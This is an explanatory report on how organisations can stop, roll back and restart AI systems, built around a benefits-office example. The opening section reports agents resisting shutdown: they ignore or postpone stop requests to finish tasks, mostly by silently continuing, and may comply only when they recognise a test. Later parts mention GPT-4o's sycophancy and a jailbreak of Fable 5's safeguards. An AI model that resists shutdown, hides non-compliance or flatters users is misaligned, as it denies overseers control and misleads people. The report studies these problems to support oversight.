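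Signatures didn't eliminate non-compliance. In the real conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. In their explanations, models sometimes put the task first and sometimes mentioned work that was nearly done. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. A person might do the same, and the delay might even be helpful in an ordinary shutdown, but it would be dangerous if the repair was the reason for the stop.

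The wording affected the results too. One request said that the agent had used 95% of its text-processing allowance and must stop immediately. Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without signatures, models ignored this request in 21% of the software repairs and 31% of the command-line tasks, but ignored a request that mentioned a human overseer and an emergency halt in only 1% and 3%. An operator should therefore say plainly that a person has ordered the stop and leave out any reason the agent could read as a deadline.

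An agent that doesn't comply with a stop request may not openly refuse, either. Without signatures, the agent continued its task without declining to stop in 77% of the non-compliant responses. A control program would have caught these cases by checking for further activity, but not by searching the agent's replies for objections.

The two experiments measure different things, so the drop from around 90% to a few per cent doesn't prove that models have improved. Schlatter and colleagues tested whether a model would let a shutdown happen. Biyani and colleagues asked the model to carry out the shutdown itself and recorded only its response at that point, so a model that carried on might have stopped a step later. Their scoring was also strict. In the real conversations, the researchers could assign a reason to some of the non-compliant responses, and in 18.5% of those the model agreed to stop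 but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like a slip than resistance.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

A low rate of ignored shutdown requests in testing is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Models can sometimes recognise a test and may act differently when they do. Suppose a model recognises 90% of shutdown tests and always complies in those, but ignores one request in ten when it believes the situation is real. It would ignore 1% of requests in testing but could ignore 10% in use.

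Tests that look like ordinary work reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise a test as a test when it was built from real developer conversations than when it was built from standard benchmarks. But the judges' opinions don't show whether the tested models recognised the tests. The models also didn't consistently ignore more requests in the real conversations. Qwen and Kimi ignored more there than in the software repairs, DeepSeek ignored fewer, and four of the seven models ignored none.

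The benefits office could build similar tests from its own records by inserting a signed stop request into old sessions and rerunning them in a closed environment. If the system stopped in all of 300 randomly chosen sessions, the office could be 95% confident that it would ignore fewer than 1% of stop requests in similar sessions. That is good enough if the office relies on the agent to stop itself only during the few seconds of an orderly shutdown, and the control program then cuts it off whether or not it has stopped.

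## Settling who may order a stop

A control program can cut off an agent that ignores a stop request, but somebody with authority has to give the order. At the benefits office, no single person can recognise the fault, order a stop and carry it out. A caseworker notices that several refusals look wrong. Under the contract, only the minister responsible for benefits may suspend the system. The supplier hosts the model and can switch off the update.

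Suppose the caseworker's warning goes to a manager, then to the department's head office, then to the minister, whose order goes to the supplier. If each of the four steps takes two days, the update wrongly refuses another 144 people after somebody notices the fault, even though the switch works. Perez expects this problem to be worse with AI agents, because several companies may each control part of the system and the one that profits from it has little incentive to stop it.

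### Five questions to answer beforehand

A stop plan should settle who may order a stop, on what evidence, who can object, who answers for a late or needless stop, and who permits the restart. The benefits office could answer like this:

| Question | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order it? | The minister | The manager on duty, for up to three days; the minister, for longer |
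| On what evidence? | Whatever convinces the minister | A corrupt payment file, or five wrong refusals in 100 audited claims soon after an update |
| Who can object? | The supplier, in private | The supplier or a claimant, in writing, while the stop stays in force |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Probably the caseworker | Whoever had the evidence and the power to act |
| Who permits the restart? | The supplier, once it considers the fault fixed | A second manager, after a new audit |

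California's rules for oil refineries divide authority similarly. Perez recounts that after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Under federal law, a worker who noticed a danger had only the right to refuse work that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure them. At the benefits office, a caseworker's recommendation should reach the manager the same day, and a manager who rejects it should have to record why. The manager also needs a way to carry out the order, such as control over the letters and the payment file, or a contract that requires the supplier to act within an hour.

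How much evidence the manager needs depends on how the harm of a needless stop compares with the harm of waiting. Suppose the office considers one wrongful refusal as bad as making 20 people wait an extra day. Holding all refusals for a day delays about 120 answers, which is as bad as six wrongful refusals. If the update is faulty, the hold prevents 18 wrongful refusals. The manager should therefore order the hold whenever the chance of a fault is above one in three (6 ÷ 18), without waiting for proof.

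The same audit result can pass that threshold in one week and miss it in another. The office's weekly audit catches the faulty update 56% of the time and gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If one update in ten is faulty, an alarm just after an update puts the chance of a fault at about 55%:

*0.1 × 0.56 ÷ (0.1 × 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.55*

In a quiet month, when the chance of a fault is perhaps 1%, the same result raises it only to about 10%, so a second audit would be a better response than a stop.

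The supplier has a reason to declare the fault fixed, so somebody else should decide when to restart. The US aviation regulator handled this well in January 2013, when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly the planes again once they had modified the battery system by a method the regulator approved. The regulator set no return date and did not require investigators to finish their work first.

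### Answering for a late or needless stop

People will tend to stop a system too late if they are blamed only for needless stops. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch even if they had one, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. The manager at the benefits office has a similar problem. A needless hold creates a backlog that everyone can see the next morning, while the appeals from a late hold arrive a month later.

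Existing law gives little guidance. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't settle who is responsible if somebody stops a system too late or without good reason. Perez warns that the blame may fall on a "liability sponge", a frontline worker who had no real control over the system. Ben Green's review of 41 policies on human oversight, which Perez cites, concluded that the policies make algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform. A caseworker who approves 120 refusals a day could easily be blamed for the supplier's update.

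It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. If the contract gives the supplier an hour to carry out an order and the supplier takes a day, it could pay the cost of correcting that day's refusals. If the manager ignores the agreed evidence, the office should answer for the delay. A manager who acts on that evidence in good faith should face no penalty, even if the system turns out to be sound.

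Deliberate misuse is different, and London's railway byelaws punish anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. It is often impossible to identify who pressed a public alarm, but the benefits office can log every stop order under the name of the person who gave it.

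A government can also order a stop that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court suspended the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban with the same effect, so the drilling companies gained little from winning in court. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs, though the oil spill may have caused some of those losses.

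To limit this kind of damage, Perez recommends that an emergency order name the activity it halts, give reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short time unless the authority shows that it is still necessary. Perez also recommends that the affected companies be able to get a prompt review.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also investigated how often a lack of power to order a stop is the real obstacle. The data came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400.

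Both models read the same summaries and news reports, and neither saw the other's answers. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. If a stop was feasible but did not happen, they also recorded whether the missing element was legal or technical. Perez resolved disagreements by reviewing cases personally and applying a set of fixed rules. The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

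In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical cut-off worked | 32 |

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after it produced racist messages. In 2021 California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars. Built-in cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop.

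In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but had not been put in place. Perez coded 506 of those as lacking legal authority and 126 as lacking technology. One of the 506 involved COMPAS, a program that helps American courts predict whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers had documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

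The pattern reverses for agents and physical harm. The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35 such incidents that involved agents and in 51 of the 64 that caused physical harm. Most of those 30 agents were vehicles or robots and six were software agents, so we can infer little from this result about an agent in an office. The benefits office's fault falls under economic harms, where legal authority was missing in 128 of 139 cases.

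The 80% figure doesn't mean that people fail to stop four out of five faulty AI systems, because a fault stopped before it does much damage is less likely to make the news and enter the database. Perez also counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm. When a security robot knocked over a child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop because the collision was already over.

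The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since both models chose "no stop" most of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The finding that most incidents had no stop still looks reliable, because 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout had none.

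The split between legal and technical causes is much less certain, because many of the cases depend on one coding rule. Under that rule, harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms counts as a legal gap, because the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content. But the study also accepts that no one can reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical limit. When Perez counted as technical the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. However, both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all of those counted as technical, the legal share would be 41%.

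### What existing laws require

The law contains few powers to stop a running AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop something. This count makes such powers look rarer in law than they are, because thirteen of the forty are similar US state laws on companion chatbots and nine are technical standards or voluntary company commitments. But only three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, one of Korea's two laws and Vietnam's law. The other four, from California, China and Korea, mainly restrict a service or a customer's right to use one.

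The AI Act classes systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. Four of its provisions matter most here:

- **Article 14(4)(e)** requires the supplier to let overseers interrupt a high-risk system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". No public authority has the power to press it.
- **Article 26(5)** requires the organisation using the system to suspend it, and to inform the supplier and the regulator, if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
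- **Article 79** lets a national regulator order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the Act's rules, within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't, the regulator must step in itself.
- **Article 93** lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

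Under Article 26(5), the benefits office would have to suspend the faulty update without waiting for the regulator. Waiting 15 working days would mean 378 more wrongful refusals. But the Act doesn't specify whose judgement counts inside the office, so a caseworker who suspects a fault could still have to wait for the minister. The office also relies on the supplier for the instructions and much of the information it needs to recognise a risk. If the office put its own name on the system, it would take over the supplier's legal duties, including the duty to provide a way to stop it, while the supplier continued to run the model.

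The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them until December 2027 for systems like the benefits office's and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 79 and 93 keep the August 2026 date, but a regulator can't fault a supplier for leaving out the stop button until the postponed duties apply.

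Korea gives officials a more direct power. The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function. The emergency power probably wouldn't cover a wrongly refused benefit unless the claimant's life or health was in immediate danger. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

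Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping a system most clearly, in Perez's view. After a serious incident, the developer and the supplier must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Because both duties begin with a serious incident, a slow rise in wrongful refusals might not trigger either. No law in the survey specifies who may approve a restart.

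### The dispute over government stop powers

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the model down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that sells access would be covered only if it also earned at least $500 million a year from the system.

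A proposed House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of frontier AI after consulting commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers including a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. FindLaw also lists a system's attempts at concealment.

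Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu argues the power is necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm". Supporters also see the OpenAI incident as evidence that voluntary commitments aren't enough. Moran, quoted in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, wants AI to keep advancing but sees people's ability to control what they build as a matter of stewardship.

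Critics fear that the government would abuse this power, and Charles (2026) warns in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that it could shut down AI "on a whim". The bill offers some protection, since a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get an answer within five days and then go to a federal appeals court, although the order would stay in force in the meantime. A stronger objection is that an order could be open-ended. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming. Anthropic takes a middle position. After the government order that led it to withdraw Fable 5, it accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

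The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, and the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident, and in that time an agent corrupting 50 records a second could damage almost 65 million.

It would not help the benefits office either. If each wrongful refusal cost a claimant $5,000, the faulty update would take about three years to cause $100 million in damage.

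By late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In January he will join the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House. The original text of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would oppose any federal law that kept states from setting stricter rules. On 19 November one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed letting states keep more protective laws, but had not yet published a revised text.

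On 18 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues count the order among recent proposals to require such a switch. California already makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents, but the office that receives the reports has no power to halt a model. In an article dated 4 October, Perez found no American law or order specific to AI that lets an official stop a running system, which suggests that Newsom's order has not yet created that power. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure.

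*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The objection in the headline is that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain whatever it did at home. That is a fair point about a runaway system on American servers, which a British official could not switch off, but it is much weaker for everyday faults, because Parliament could give a regulator the power to make a British benefits office stop using a system wherever its model runs.

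## Withdrawing a model and bringing it back

After a manager orders the system stopped, the benefits office needs a replacement. The previous model is the obvious choice, but it will decide cases as it did before only if the office also restores everything else that affected its decisions.

### What an old version consists of

A model's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it, but its behaviour also depends on the text and software around it. At the benefits office, six parts have to match:

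| Part | What can go wrong in a rollback | What to keep before each release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier has deleted the old model | The model itself, or a contract that obliges the supplier to keep it available |
| Instructions | The old model follows wording that staff wrote for the new one | The full text, and settings such as how long the model may reason |
| Tools | The old model asks for a database field that has a new name | The version of every tool |
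| Search index | The old model looks up rules in documents that staff have since replaced | A dated copy of the documents and the index |
| Stored memory | The old model reads notes that the faulty one wrote | A copy from before the release, and a label on each later note showing which version wrote it |
| Safety filters | Filters adjusted to the new model miss the old one's mistakes | The filters and their thresholds |

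If each part has an old and a new setting, there are 64 possible combinations, and the office has probably tested only two of them. The engineering blog post *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code* (tianpan.co) warns that restoring one part alone may create a combination nobody has tested.

Restoring all six parts can also be a mistake. If benefit rates rose last week, the old search index would give claimants last year's rates. If somebody has since strengthened a filter against an attack, restoring the old filter would make the system vulnerable to that attack again. The office then needs a mixture of old and new parts, which it must test like any other new version.

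Sometimes the model isn't at fault at all. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the models reasoned by default. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Claude carried on working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen to do what it was doing. The fix took 15 days.
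- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the line after four days.

Developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, had no such problems. Going back from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 wouldn't have helped, because Claude Code gave both models the same short-answer instruction. A user might reasonably have tried it, though, since the instruction came out alongside Opus 4.7, which was new. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction. Anthropic discovered the harm only when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It now runs broad tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions.

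To check a rollback, the benefits office can save 200 claims with the old version's decisions before each release, then run the same claims again after the rollback. If the decisions differ by more than they normally do between two runs of the old version, some part of the restored system doesn't match the original. The office should also keep a copy of the faulty version, because investigators will need it to reproduce the fault. Perez found no law, standard or company policy that fully sets out what an organisation must preserve after a stop.

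### OpenAI reverses a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The dates below come from OpenAI's reports *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and from a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

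| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version, paying users are about to get it, and OpenAI publishes its first report |
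| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a fuller report |

OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem. The full rollback took another 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The change to the instructions was a quick partial fix in the meantime.

Before the release, a few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy. But the release process included no test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

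A larger trial would probably have led to the same mistake and made people more confident in it, since people tend to like being flattered. The benefits office would have this problem if it judged updates by claimants' satisfaction, because a version that approved everybody would score very well.

OpenAI's explanation changed between the two reports. On 29 April it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May it thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause the problem. Testing the changes separately could not have revealed such a combined effect. One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

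OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. That last commitment would have stopped the April update, but it may be hard to keep. Somebody will find almost any new model slightly off, and a company that delays every launch for that reason will soon start overruling its testers again.

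### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government made it do so, whereas OpenAI chose to reverse its own update. Anthropic didn't accept that the model was faulty. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June, two days after the public release, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. The times for 12 June come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

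| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter barring foreign nationals from both models unless it obtains a licence |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has taken both models offline for everyone |
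| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. Anthropic took them down about nine hours after the phone call and less than five hours after the letter. The company says officials gave no details of the threat when they called. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

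The letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. Withdrawing a model from only some users requires controls that can already distinguish them from the rest.

Mythos 5 was easier to handle because Anthropic had given it only to organisations it knew by name. Weeks earlier, officials had asked the company to cut one telecommunications firm off from an earlier Mythos model, and a source told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly did. The same arrangement let Mythos 5 come back first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June exemption covered selected partners and their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort those employees by nationality.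 Fable 5, which was available to hundreds of millions of people, had no comparable list.

Fable 5 might have gone offline for Americans even with finer controls. After reading the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said he realised it meant taking the models down. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Nationality checks would also require a company to collect identity documents from a huge number of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. Controls by organisation, country and type of request would intrude less and be useful in more kinds of emergency.

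### The government's case and Anthropic's

In its letter, the government cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official accuses Anthropic of releasing the model despite knowing that someone could bypass its safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

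Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that withdrawing models for such findings would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government had approved the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

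This comparison is good evidence that the demonstrated bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. But the comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern. A gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is unusually good at hacking, because the next gap might expose those abilities. The government could have supported that argument with evidence but did not publish its evaluation.

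### What people lose when a model goes

Withdrawing a model hurts people who rely on it, even if the withdrawal is justified. One Fable 5 customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so businesses that could switch to one of them could keep working, with some loss of quality. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) urges organisations to plan for a shutdown. At a minimum, a business should test its instructions and tools on a second model before it needs one.

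Some users become attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI could give way because no emergency had prompted the removal. After a safety withdrawal, the same pressure could lead a company to restart a model too soon. Notice and a period when both models are available, which tianpan.co recommends, make a planned retirement easier but aren't possible in an emergency.

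An organisation may also find that its staff can no longer do the work as well as before. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor had AI help.

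Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

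The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the two groups of patients came from different months. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations instead of 795, after Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed up appointments. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of their inspection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap.

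The results with AI also raise doubts. Other trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, but doctors using it in the Polish centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it. A change in the patients or the pace of work could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

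A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, comes closer to testing a withdrawal. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients beforehand, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the periods before and after AI use, but the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a fall to about 27%. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent. An organisation therefore has to measure whether its own staff have kept their skills.

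### How a weak fallback delays the stop

A manager who has no good fallback will want more evidence before ordering a stop. When the benefits office counted one wrongful refusal as being as bad as 20 people waiting an extra day, a one-day hold on refusals made sense if the chance of a fault was above one in three. Longer holds need stronger evidence, because people whose claims the office held on Monday are still waiting on Friday. If the office holds 120 claims a day for *d* days and clears them all at the end, then:

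*chance of a fault needed = (120 × d × (d + 1) ÷ 2 ÷ 20) ÷ (18 × d) = (d + 1) ÷ 6*

If clerks could decide half of the held claims each day, as accurately as the old version, the manager would need only half as much certainty:

| Length of the hold | Chance of a fault needed, no fallback | Chance of a fault needed, clerks decide half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33% | 17% |
| 3 days | 67% | 33% |
| 5 days | 100% | 50% |

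Without a fallback, a five-day hold breaks even only if the manager is certain of the fault. Becoming more certain takes time, and each extra week of checking means 126 more wrongful refusals.

Stopping a faulty system also does less good when the staff who take over are out of practice. Suppose practised clerks wrongly refuse 2% of claims, but clerks who haven't decided one by hand for a year wrongly refuse 4%. If the out-of-practice clerks took over all 600 daily claims from the faulty update, they would prevent 6 wrongful refusals a day, while practised clerks would prevent 18.

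### Rehearsing the fallback

If each claim takes 20 minutes, the office needs about 27 clerks working a seven-and-a-half-hour day to decide all 600. If only ten clerks still know how to decide claims, they can decide 225 that day and 375 have to wait. The office should work this out before it has to stop the system.

The office can find out by switching the system off for a day every few months and recording how soon the clerks make their first decision, how many claims they finish and how many they get wrong. A first rehearsal might cover only 60 claims, in case it goes badly. After a full day with ten clerks, the system could clear the remaining claims within two days, since it can decide 200 more claims a day than arrive. A one-day rehearsal won't show how tired people are by the third day, so the office should occasionally run a longer one.

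Clerks also need practice between rehearsals. The weekly audit of 100 claims already provides about 33 hours of practice, but only if they decide each claim before seeing the system's answer. The office should rotate this work among all its clerks, especially those who joined after the AI system was introduced and have never decided a claim without it.

### Tests before a restart

Axios reports, citing a US official, that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes to Fable 5 insufficient and prompted further fixes before the model returned. Agency heads then gradually gave their approval. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and says CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

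Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

The independent check and the possibility of another stop are worth copying. The published result is less reassuring because it covers only one technique. Even for that technique, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so a restart test should measure what the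 repair has made worse.

The benefits office could restart a repaired update once it has met these conditions:

1. Staff can reproduce the fault in the withdrawn version but not in the repaired one.
2. Somebody other than the supplier audits 190 new claims in a shadow run and finds at most seven wrong refusals.
3. The repaired version does no worse than the old one on the 200 saved claims, once a clerk has checked the correct answers.
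4. The clerks and the stop control remain ready while the update returns in stages.

The audit has to use new claims because the supplier could adjust the repair to fix every known mistake and still leave similar ones. If nobody can reproduce the fault, the repaired update should stay off.

Restoring the old version requires less proof. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o before it had worked out why the update flattered people, and then had time to investigate. The benefits office could likewise restore its old version as soon as the replayed claims match.

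## Undoing what an agent has already done

Restoring the old version of a benefits office's system changes what the system does next, but it doesn't undo the letters, payments and debts that the faulty version produced. Similarly, halting an agent that has sent money to the wrong account doesn't bring the money back.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the agent's state from the state of the world. The agent's state is the text it has read and written during the task, and an operator can always reset it by deleting everything after a chosen point. The state of the world includes bookings, bank balances and what people have read, and nobody can reset all of it.

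Resetting only the agent can make it repeat a payment it has already made, as can stopping it abruptly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) mentions a program called ACRFence that guards against this by recording irreversible effects outside the agent and limiting what a restored agent may retry.

### Which actions people can undo

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, don't change the world.
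- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. An agent that has created a file can delete it.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result. An agent can cancel a ticket and pay a fee.
- **Irreversible** actions have no remedy, or only one that costs too much. An agent may have deleted the only copy of some data.

The first name, "idempotent", is misleading. In mathematics, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Repeating such an action does no further harm, but doing it the first time still may. For example, marking a claim "refused" a second time changes nothing, but the claimant has already been denied the money.

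Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. The extra class, R3, covers actions that are hard to recover from because the remedy needs another person or an outside process. They are also stricter about exact restoration, which requires three things:

1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can write that state back without anyone else's help.
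3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

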